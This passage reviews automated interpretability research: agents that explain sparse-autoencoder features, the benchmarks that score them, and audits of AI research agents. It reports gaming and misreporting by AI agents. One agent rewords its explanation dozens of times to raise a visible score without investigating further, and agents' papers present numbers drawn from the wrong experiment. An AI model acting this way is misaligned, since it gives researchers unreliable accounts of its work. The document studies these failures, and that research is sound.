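Suppose a feature is active on month names in announcements of upcoming events, such as "The fair opens on 3 June", and sometimes on weekdays in the same kind of text. One explanation is "names of months". It is slightly wrong, because it leaves out the weekdays and includes months in accounts of past events. A second explanation states the rule correctly.

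The detection test has ten activating excerpts, nine with a month and one with only a weekday, and ten random excerpts, one of which mentions a month in the past. The scorer can easily apply "names of months", but to apply the full rule it has to decide whether a 32-token excerpt announces a coming event. Suppose it can't tell for four of the activating excerpts and answers "no" for them.

| Explanation | Activating excerpts accepted | Random excerpts rejected | Score | Score with ten near misses |
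|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Names of months" | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 45% |
| Full rule, applied perfectly | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Full rule, scorer unsure | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

The two qualifications can raise the score by only two excerpts in total, because random text seldom mentions a month, and the doubt they create lowers it by four. In the last column, the experimenter has replaced the random excerpts with ten that mention months in the past. The crude explanation wrongly matches all ten, so the accurate one scores much higher. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scoring methods need better-chosen non-activating excerpts.

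### An agent against one-shot labels and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne ran into this problem when they built an agent to improve on Delphi. They did the work in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and reported it in a forum post rather than a reviewed paper.

The researchers began by reading Delphi's explanations of 50 features from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They judged 19 of the 50 (38%) faulty by their own criteria, which included brevity and a clear statement of any effect on the output. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the inputs to a feature that was better described by its effect on the output. Three were hard to read, including one that took 89 words to list weekday markers and time ranges, and only two were factually wrong.

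Their agent can fetch excerpts that activate the feature strongly or weakly, see which next words the feature makes more likely, steer the network, save notes, and score a draft explanation whenever it likes. It tests a hypothesis in four ways:

- It writes texts that should activate the feature.
- It writes texts that should not. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", it wrote sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence.
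- It writes pairs of texts that differ only in the element the hypothesis names.
- It writes awkward cases intended to make the current hypothesis fail.

For comparison, expert interpretability researchers wrote their own explanations using Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up SAE features, trying out prompts and steering models. All three sets went through the same tests.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
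|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

The post's summary gives the experts 58%, but that is their detection score alone, set beside the other methods' full averages.

The 2.2-point gap between Delphi and the agent means very little with only 27 features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable such scores are on two other language models. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, where 1 means perfectly repeatable and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they drew a fresh sample of activating texts, the shares for the two models were 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. Averages over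 a couple of hundred features were much steadier, but averaging over 27 removes less of this noise.

The experts' deficit of more than 20 points on detection is too large and consistent to dismiss in the same way. One feature shows where some of it came from. Delphi's explanation, "so far", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Any excerpt that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the experts', so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating excerpts with the experts' version. The experts could lose points only on inactive excerpts containing "thus far" or "to date", and those phrases are too rare to explain a 38-point gap, so the scorer almost certainly misapplied the longer explanation.

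That scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, which also wrote the agent's and Delphi's explanations. A larger model might handle qualifications better, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores even on detection and fuzzing. Haiku's own phrasing may also be easier for it to apply than a person's.

### How the agent pursued the score

The agent's explanations were sometimes noticeably better than Delphi's. Delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's explanations generally shorter and easier to read.

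But the agent could see its score as it worked, and often tried to raise the score instead of learning more about the feature. In one run, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then reworded its explanation 45 times without investigating further, for a 2% improvement. Rewording can raise a score by luck. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations without changing their meaning, only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores was repeatable.

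The agent could use steering to change a feature's activity and observe the effect on the network's output. It rarely did so, because the results did not improve detection or fuzzing scores. The researchers also rewrote the agent's instructions to get better results, and as they did, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

They also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies on each feature and kept the explanation that scored highest. The script scored higher than both Delphi and the agent. Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, so the script's explanations may have been no better than theirs. Still, the agent ought to have done better than the script, because it reasons about what to test next and the script only compares scores.

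The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, labelling all 16,000 or so features in that SAE would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing one-shot explanations with Llama at $200 for a million features.

### Gains from iteration in SAGE

Other groups report that iteration helps. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that starts with four hypotheses about a feature. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the response, and then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis or tries a different text. They compared the agent with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on 120 features from three language models, using GPT-5 and the same example texts for both.

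Han and colleagues used two scores. For *generative accuracy*, a language model writes sentences from the explanation alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. *Predictive accuracy* is simulation scoring on texts that SAGE had not seen. The table shows their results averaged over four layers per model.

| Target network | Generative: one-shot | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: one-shot | Predictive: SAGE |
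|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubled generative accuracy, but that score is nearly the same test the agent runs on its own hypotheses. Predictive accuracy is a better check because the agent did not optimize against it. Average predictive accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71. This gain is small but probably real, since SAGE was ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and layer and tied in the other. If the two methods were equally good, SAGE would win all 11 untied comparisons about once in 2,000 tries.

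In one example, SAGE's experiments narrowed an existing label. Neuronpedia had labeled a feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it detects only "can't".

Generative accuracy exposes a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. Sentences written from the label "n't" would often contain "won't" or "don't" and fail to activate the feature. But if a feature is active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the label "so far" could still get a perfect score, because every sentence written from it would activate the feature. Detection with random excerpts has roughly the opposite weakness, because few random excerpts contain text that fits an overly broad label without activating the feature. An agent that learns exactly where a feature stops responding will therefore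 look better on generative accuracy than on detection, which may be part of the reason SAGE beat its baseline and the SPAR agent did not. SAGE also ran on a stronger model.

### InterpAgent's two loops

InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, has one loop for finding features and another for explaining them.

The discovery loop starts from groups of prompts, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages. It records every feature's activity on every prompt and selects features that are much more active on one group than on the rest. A language model then discards the candidates that look irrelevant. For Romance languages, the search produced 2,453 candidates, of which 18 remained.

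Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, who built InterpAgent, also ran this search directly on the neurons of a small network trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues had already identified by hand four of its neurons that help close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. It missed one that responds to both single and double quotes, because the search can only find neurons that distinguish between predefined groups of prompts, and these groups separated single quotes from double quotes.

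The explanation loop starts from a one-shot label. The agent writes texts that should and should not activate the feature, measures how the feature responds, and revises the label up to four times. It then ranks the original label and the revisions by their average position on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, embedding similarity, a language model's assessment, and how strongly the feature's activity separates the two sets of texts.

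A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of revision, because each original label is compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and in its largest run each of the five versions ranked first between 17.5% and 24.5% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. However, revisions often resemble each other, and the scores of near-copies would rise and fall together. That would lower the figure expected from chance towards 50%, so the Gemini and Claude results could reflect some improvement.

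The ranking also uses the same seven measures that the agent tries to improve, so it can't show whether the gains would hold under a different scorer. SAGE's predictive accuracy is the only independent check among the three agents, and SAGE lost most of its apparent advantage on that measure.

Some individual revisions look like real improvements. One original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but missed that the feature responds to informal French. The revisions all mention French. However, the original still scored 0.89 out of 1 on detection, which used only five texts of each kind. Two revisions with almost the same wording also differed greatly in how well the feature's activity separated the test texts. One had a large effect in the expected direction and the other had a moderate effect in the wrong direction, so the ranking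 of such similar labels is mostly noise.

InterpAgent costs about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, which is 34 times the cost of a one-shot label from the same model but far below the SPAR agent's cost. The InterpAgent paper's estimate for GPT-5.4 is $0.12 per feature.

### Weak agents, a limited score or untidy features

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that their agent tied with Delphi because both scored close to the highest achievable score, and that this score is limited because many SAE features have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence. They sorted their 27 features by how much of each feature's total activity fell on its most common token.

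| Share on the most common token | Features | Best of the three | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Scores fall as a feature's activity spreads over more tokens, but this can't explain why the experts did badly. They were still about 20 points behind Delphi on the five features with the most concentrated activity. The column of best scores isn't a true upper limit, because it shows only the best of three attempts with one scorer, and the script's average was higher than either automated method's.

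*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives more direct evidence that some features are untidy. It tested features without using their explanations. A language model wrote new texts similar to a feature's activating examples, and the researchers checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. People then compared the texts that had failed to activate a feature with genuine activating examples, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of other genuine examples. No description of the texts could be right for such a feature, because texts of the same kind sometimes activate it and sometimes don't.

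Those 82 features are about 6% of the total. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrongly cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have this problem. The true share could be higher than 6%, since Tian and colleagues first excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that the problem is worse in larger SAEs, and theirs had about a million features, compared with 16,000 in the SPAR study.

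The agent often lost track of early findings during its runs, which used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But better investigation might not have raised the agent's score, because the experts could run much the same kinds of experiment and scored far lower.

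All three accounts are probably partly true, but the scorer's difficulty with qualified explanations best explains the experts' low scores, which are the most striking result. This assumes that the experts' explanations were accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe they were, and report that one explanation held up in manual tests despite scoring below chance on both detection and fuzzing. But they also set the criteria for a good explanation, so an independent check would be more convincing. The experts' explanations scored almost the same as the others on the embedding test, which doesn't depend on a model applying the explanation as a rule, but that test is a weak guide to human judgment.

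### Features best described by their effect on output

Detection and fuzzing only test whether an explanation predicts where a feature activates, so a high score on either doesn't establish a mechanism hypothesis. Some features are also easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the network produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output.

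Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the network's output. One feature is active on texts about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the network write about war. Each finding alone is an incomplete description, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

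The input test checks whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature more than neutral texts do. For the output test, researchers steer the network with the feature and then with two others chosen at random. A language model then picks which of the three sets of output fits the explanation. Explanations based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on the words a feature promotes usually did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

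They also tested explanations selected by prediction score. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the research organization Transluce had generated several explanations from activating texts and kept the one with the best simulation score. This selection raised success on the input test from 85.6% to 89.8%, the highest of any method. On the output test, the selected explanations still did worse than those based on the words each neuron promotes.

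An agent that works towards a prediction score is under the same pressure throughout its investigation. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by their output, and report that every automated method got these wrong. Experts explained one of these features as anticipating a next word related to applications, and their explanation scored 55% on detection. Delphi's explanation, which described the input patterns, scored 85.5%. An agent that had found the experts' explanation would have had good reason to replace it with Delphi's.

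InterpAgent avoids part of this problem by letting a user request a steering test. In one test, amplifying a feature that the agent had linked to Spanish changed the network's completion of "Hello, my name is" from "Michael" and the University of Iowa to "Carlos" and a university in Costa Rica. But the test is optional, and by default an explanation that predicts the effect of steering ranks no higher for doing so.

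The final explanations are therefore a poor guide to the range of hypotheses an agent can form. If nearly all of them are short descriptions of input texts, the agent may never have thought of anything else, or it may have dropped a better hypothesis because it scored lower. Only the record of the investigation can show which happened. In the SPAR runs, that record includes useful observations that the agent left out of its answer.

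## Searches for the feature that represents a given concept

The agents in the previous section started with a feature and looked for words to describe it. A researcher may instead know which concept matters and need to find the feature that represents it among many thousands. InterpAgent's discovery loop did this by comparing groups of prompts statistically. In September 2026, Tan and colleagues published SAEScientist-Bench, which tests whether agents can find the feature by experimenting with texts they write themselves.

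### The task and its three scores

The target network is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. Tan and colleagues use one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 9 and another for layer 20, each with 131,072 features. Each task gives the agent one concept and one layer. The 17 concepts include cats, job postings, tax filing, clinical symptoms and six languages. Three of the concepts appear at both layers, which makes 20 tasks.

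The agent can make two kinds of call. In a retrieval call, it submits texts and gets back the features that are most active on each one. In a test call, it names features and learns how active they are on its texts. It has an hour to choose a single feature to submit. The researchers ran ten agents three times on every task.

The researchers compare each submission with a reference they call the expert feature. For cats, this is a preset that Neuronpedia offers for steering. For concepts without a preset, they used their own texts to find candidate features and then checked them. The scores use 20 texts that the agent never sees: eight that express the concept, eight near misses and four unrelated ones. A feature's activity on a text is its average activity over the three tokens where it is most active.

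The *rank score* measures how prominent the feature is. For each of the eight target texts, the researchers sort the whole dictionary by activity and note the feature's position. If *r*ₐ is the average position of the agent's feature and *r*ₑ that of the expert's, then:

rank score = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r*ₑ + *r*ₐ)

If the expert's feature has an average position of 5 and the agent's has 15, the score is 100 × 10/20 = 50.

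The *selectivity score* pairs each of the eight target texts with each of the 12 others, which gives 96 pairs. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the feature is more active on the target text, counting ties as half, then:

selectivity score = 100 × (2*p* − 1)

A feature that can't distinguish the two kinds of text scores about 0.

To compute the *steering score*, the researchers steer the network with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. It also rates an unsteered answer and one steered in a random direction, with none of the answers labeled. The score is the average gain over these controls, as a percentage of the maximum rating.

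The overall score is the average of the rank, selectivity and steering scores. In one run on Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with an average position of 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert's, so its rank score was 100 × 26/655.6 = 3.97. The feature won all 96 pairs, for a selectivity score of 100. Its ratings added up to 71 out of a possible 80, for a steering score of 88.75. Its overall score was 64.24.

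### How close the agents came

| Score | Best agent | Expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |
| Selectivity | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 | 57.75 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had the best overall score, but Claude Opus 5 was less than half a point behind. Such a small difference means little, because the agents were inconsistent. Each agent chose the same feature in all three of its runs on only 20% to 55% of tasks. Grok 4.6 had the best steering score. Even if it had submitted the best-steering feature from its three attempts at each task, its score would have been 46.00, well below the expert features' average.

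Opus 5 came across the expert feature in the dictionary in 57 of its 60 runs but submitted it in only 25. In another 27 runs, it tested the expert feature and chose a different one.

Agents submitted alternatives to the expert feature mainly on certain tasks. On 13 of the 20 tasks, every agent did so at least once. On the other seven, Opus 5 submitted the expert feature in 20 of 21 runs.

### A "cat" feature and a "Portuguese" feature

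In the cat task, Opus 5 considered feature 19127, which was more active than any other in the dictionary on "My cat sleeps on the windowsill". Before deciding whether to submit it, Opus 5 also tried texts that contain the letters "cat" but are unrelated to the animal.

| Text | Feature 19127 | Expert feature |
|---|---|---|
| "My cat sleeps on the windowsill" | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
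| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

Opus 5 rejected feature 19127 and submitted the expert feature. It also compared the expert feature with a third candidate, which was very active on a text about twitching whiskers and pouncing but much less active on one about purring and tortoiseshell markings. The expert feature was very active on both.

Tan and colleagues report that Opus 5 identified feature 19127 as a detector of the letters "cat". That explanation is probably wrong. In the Portuguese task, which uses the same layer and dictionary, Kimi K3 measured the same feature at 35.33 on an English account of a trip to the market and 39.75 on the Spanish version, and neither text contains "cat". The feature seems to respond to a wide range of text, which Opus 5 would have seen if it had tested a sentence on an unrelated topic. Opus 5 was still right to reject the feature, and the benchmark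 scores only the choice, so a wrong explanation doesn't lower the agent's score.

In the Portuguese task, Opus 5 designed a sensible test and then ignored the result. It wrote the same short story about going to a bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. A feature for Portuguese should be most active on the Portuguese version, but the feature Opus 5 later submitted scored 3.81 on the Portuguese, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English.

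In the hidden texts, the feature was clearly active on five of the eight Portuguese sentences but inactive or nearly inactive on the other three, so the problem may be that it represents something narrower than Portuguese. Its overall score was 13.9.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when searching for a feature that represents clinical symptoms. It ruled out candidates that responded to hospital administration or to a customer's complaint about a damaged product. The feature it chose scored 70.25 on a patient's background that mentioned no symptoms, only facts such as his job, family and drinking habits, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this response as negligible. When the researchers steered the network with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, it answered as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

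In both cases the agent had the evidence it needed. GPT-4 made a similar error on the steep drop in FIND, where it queried the right inputs but put the drop in the wrong place.

### Many texts, many candidates or few trials

The agents searched in noticeably different ways. The table shows averages per run, with the overall score in the last column.

| Agent | Calls | Different texts | Features tested | Overall score |
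|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 39 | 32 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9 | 78 | 80 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.8 | 51 | 14 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8.6 | 62 | 52 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 38 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.7 | 83 | 67 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0 | 115 | 20 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 51 | 23 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.3 | 33 | 40 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.1 | 88 | 22 | 50 |

Sol wrote the most texts and tested them on fairly few features. Opus 5 screened the most features. Kimi made few calls and rarely sought more candidates after it began testing.

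None of these styles clearly works best. Kimi and GPT-5.5 made the same number of calls, but their scores were 12 points apart. Gemini made four times as many calls as Kimi and scored lower.

Tan and colleagues conclude that rigorous testing matters more than the amount of searching. The individual investigations support this, but the comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 doesn't. In 21 runs, Sonnet saw the expert feature but didn't test it, compared with 5 runs for Opus. Yet the two agents submitted it almost equally often and had nearly the same overall score, because Opus's extra tests often led it to reject the feature that the benchmark rewards.

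Testing many texts helped Sol find a feature for Portuguese. It first retrieved the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages, but none of those lists included the feature it eventually chose. It then widened the search to the top 500 and compared the candidates on translations, vocabulary lists and English texts about Portuguese. One candidate had an activity of 33.83 on a passage about Sunday mornings but zero on a request for a restaurant table, while the feature Sol chose was active on both. When Sol lengthened a one-word thank-you into a full sentence, the chosen feature's activity rose from 1.01 to 8.48. Its activity was 2.58 on a bare list of Portuguese words, which suggests that it responds more to connected Portuguese than to isolated words.

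### Responding to a concept without expressing it

An SAE detects a feature with one set of weights and writes it back into the network's activity with another. Steering uses only the second set to add the feature's direction to the activity, and the later layers determine its effect. A feature may record something about the input that those layers use indirectly, so amplifying it won't necessarily make the network generate text about the concept.

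In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this with two scores. Both use the logit lens to find the 20 words most closely linked to a feature's direction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those words. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the chance that the network produces one of those words.

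One feature that was active on the word "primary" had a high input score and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the network repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced coherent text about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues found that few features in two Gemma-2 models scored highly on both measures. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and almost no measured effect on the output, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Layers 9 and 20 are both in the first half of the 42-layer network that SAEScientist-Bench uses, so it isn't surprising that even the expert features averaged only 57.75 on steering.

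Some features in these layers steer well, but their activity on texts is a poor way to find them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. On layer 20 of the same network, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, which nearly doubled the average result on a different steering benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546.

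The agents in SAEScientist-Bench couldn't select features this way. All 4,873 calls they made to the benchmark's tools were retrieval or test calls, neither of which steers the network. The steering score therefore depends on an effect that the agents had no chance to observe. It is evidence that they often submitted features with little influence on the output, but it doesn't establish whether they could have found better ones with a steering tool.

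*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that starts from a given feature and writes three hypotheses: what activates the feature, what it promotes when amplified, and how the two are connected. DAFI can amplify the feature in a text that activates it, see which next words become more or less likely, and then try again with a different text or strength.

Liu and colleagues compared the concept that activates a feature with the concept it promotes, using 215 features for which DAFI's descriptions had passed their tests. The two concepts differed in 70.7% of the features, but most of the differing pairs were related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In 7% of the 215, the researchers found no established connection between the concepts. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes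 British forms such as "whilst".

The 70.7% figure probably overstates the problem for steering. A network that starts naming holiday destinations might well produce text about tourism, and GPT-4o would then rate it highly.

Choosing features for steering by DAFI's descriptions also worked better than using Arad and colleagues' output score in a test on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Across different numbers of retained features, DAFI's selection beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and unfiltered features by 23.2%. By these figures, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter, so its success on the larger model may not carry over.

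### Six candidates for Portuguese

The activity figures in the appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper contradict its description of the Portuguese task as an example of features that separate texts well but fail to steer. These figures cover one run for each of the ten agents, which submitted six different features in total. The selectivity scores marked "about" are derived from these figures.

| Feature | Submitted by | Selectivity | Steering |
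|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (expert) | Kimi K3 | 100 | 85.00 |
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 88.75 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 84.38 |
| 68458 | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | about 46 | 0 |
| 114418 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 0 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 40 | 0 |

All three features that separated the texts well also made the network write in Portuguese, and the three that didn't steer it separated the texts poorly. On average there is a gap between selectivity and steering, but this task doesn't show it.

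One sentence in the paper can be read as saying that Sol, Opus 4.8 and Kimi all found the expert feature. The table shows that only Kimi submitted it. The appendix's record of the agents' test texts lists the same three submissions as the table, so the sentence is either badly worded or wrong.

### Is the expert feature the right answer?

For Portuguese, Sol's feature matched the expert feature on selectivity and did slightly better on steering, but it lost almost all of its rank score and finished 31 points behind overall. Sol's tests suggest its feature may be the better match for the language. The expert feature scored 20.96 and 26.81 on two Portuguese texts and 33.67 on an English paragraph about Portuguese, whereas Sol's scored zero on the English paragraph. Opus 4.8 measured the expert feature at 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. The expert feature seems to respond to Portuguese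 and Brazil as topics as well as to Portuguese text.

The rank score is higher for more active features, whatever the reason for their activity. Feature 19127 was the most active feature in the dictionary on both the sleeping cat and the copycat killer, so it would score well on rank despite being useless as a cat feature. The rank score can also exceed 100. If the expert feature's average position were 13, an alternative with an average position of 1 would score 186. The other two scores are capped at 100, so no alternative can beat an expert feature that separates the texts perfectly.

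In the real-estate task, the expert feature is a weak standard. Sol, Grok and Kimi made nine attempts between them and never submitted it.

| Feature | Times submitted | Selectivity | Steering | Broken answers when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27182 (expert) | 0 | 100 | 39.4 | not given |
| 17219 | 7 | 83 | 90.0 | 32.5% |
| 84434 | 1 | 100 | 94.4 | 52.5% |

Sol and Grok rejected feature 84434 because it also responded to advertisements for things other than housing. Kimi accepted it because it covered more kinds of listing. Both alternatives steered more than twice as well as the expert feature, and the answers they produced followed the user's instructions better, though still badly. The feature that made more than half of the answers repetitive or incoherent scored higher because the steering score doesn't directly penalize those faults.

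The expert features also had an advantage on selectivity, because the researchers checked their candidates on the same 20 hidden texts that they later used for scoring. Tan and colleagues describe the expert features as a fixed reference and not as tuned competitors, but features picked partly for their results on these texts should be expected to score well on them. The six-point gap in selectivity may therefore be smaller on new texts.

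GPT-4o's ratings are another source of error. The expert's feature and Sol's both made the network explain 17 × 24 in Portuguese, but GPT-4o gave the expert's answer 2 and Sol's 4 for how strongly it expressed the language. Both features also made the network explain web requests in Portuguese, and there the expert's answer got 4 and Sol's got 2.5. With ratings this uneven, Sol's total lead of 3 points out of 80 on steering is too small to mean anything, but the difference between 85 and 0 is too large for rating errors to explain.

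### Concepts supplied by people

Agents in this benchmark had to be inventive mostly in writing texts that could expose a bad candidate feature. Examples include "copycat killer" and Opus 4.8's French passage about Brazil, which keeps the topic but changes the language. The researchers had already decided what to look for and that one feature should represent it, so an agent that found the concept spread over several features would still have to submit only one.

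The benchmark therefore measures how well agents search and test, not whether they can propose concepts that people have missed. Tan and colleagues list hypothesis generation without a given concept as future work. That task would need different scoring, because nobody can write eight target texts in advance for a concept nobody has thought of.

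## Audits of agents' research and reports from laboratory use

SAEScientist-Bench scores only the feature an agent submits, so Opus 5 lost no points for wrongly explaining why it had rejected a candidate "cat" feature. An audit also examines the plan, the code, the recorded results and the claims in the report. It needs no reference answer, so a finding that nobody has published can pass.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

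In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulated particle detector and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had no hint about what to measure. Three of them calculated the fraction of an event's light that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of the event's duration. At ten metres this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst from electrons.

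The agents' own data contradicted that explanation. Eulig calculated the share of light arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon and got 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons have the sharper burst. Electron events contain more light, and a few late photons lengthen the event so much that nearly all the other light falls in its first quarter. The agents' measure no longer separated the particles at 25 metres, where both scored 0.51, and their explanation gave no reason to expect that. Across the study, Eulig found a sound result with an unsound explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models.

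*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports a similar gap between predicting well and finding the right law, in simulated worlds with altered physics. In a drag task, all five runs passed the prediction test, but only one had found the true exponent. In a gravity task, four of five runs found the altered exponent, but only one of the five passed a long-range prediction test, possibly because small errors build up over several orbits. Judging the laws by prediction alone would have been wrong for at least three of the five runs in each task.

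### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents' reports can also misdescribe the work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written on open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A language model acting as judge had passed only 21 of them on integrity. To test whether the failures came from invented data, as people often assume, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand.

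About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might measure one model's accuracy and report it in its paper as another's. Searching the files for the number would rarely catch this, since that test accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. A reviewer has to find out which run produced each number, which is impossible from the paper alone.

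### How MechEvalAgent checks a project

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent called MechEvalAgent that audits interpretability research by reading the files and running the code. They tested it on 30 projects:

- **Ten replications.** A research agent received the goal and hypothesis of a published analysis, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, and had to plan and run the experiments.
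- **Ten open-ended questions.** The research agent had to form its own hypotheses about questions such as how a model represents sarcasm, or why it struggles to produce a given number of words.
- **Ten human projects.** These were code repositories from published research, including work on how GPT models store facts and on a chess-playing network.

The research agent had to supply a plan, its code, a walkthrough of the code and a report. For the human projects, Bai and colleagues took the goals and methods from the accompanying paper.

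MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items, some of which don't apply to every project. The *coherence* items check whether the code carries out the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For *reproducibility*, MechEvalAgent first checks that the code runs and works as claimed. A fresh session of the same language model then repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of 5%. For *generalizability*, MechEvalAgent tests whether the finding holds for a new model and for new data. It has three attempts to find a suitable case and needs only one success.

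Bai and colleagues ran every audit three times and failed an item if any of the three runs failed it.

### Failures in the 30 projects

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. One failed item in one run was enough for a project to be counted, so these figures make the projects sound worse than they were. The items on code quality failed 60% of the time, often because of missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. These failures seem to include errors that the research agent fixed a few steps later.

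The five items on internal consistency are more informative about the science. Bai and colleagues report an average failure rate of 27.3% across the five, and the last count in the table follows from that average.

| Item | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The report gives error bars or another measure of uncertainty | 24 |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 7 |
| The report justifies its choices and conclusions | 7 |
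| The effects are large enough to matter | 2 |
| The conclusions match the recorded results | 1 |

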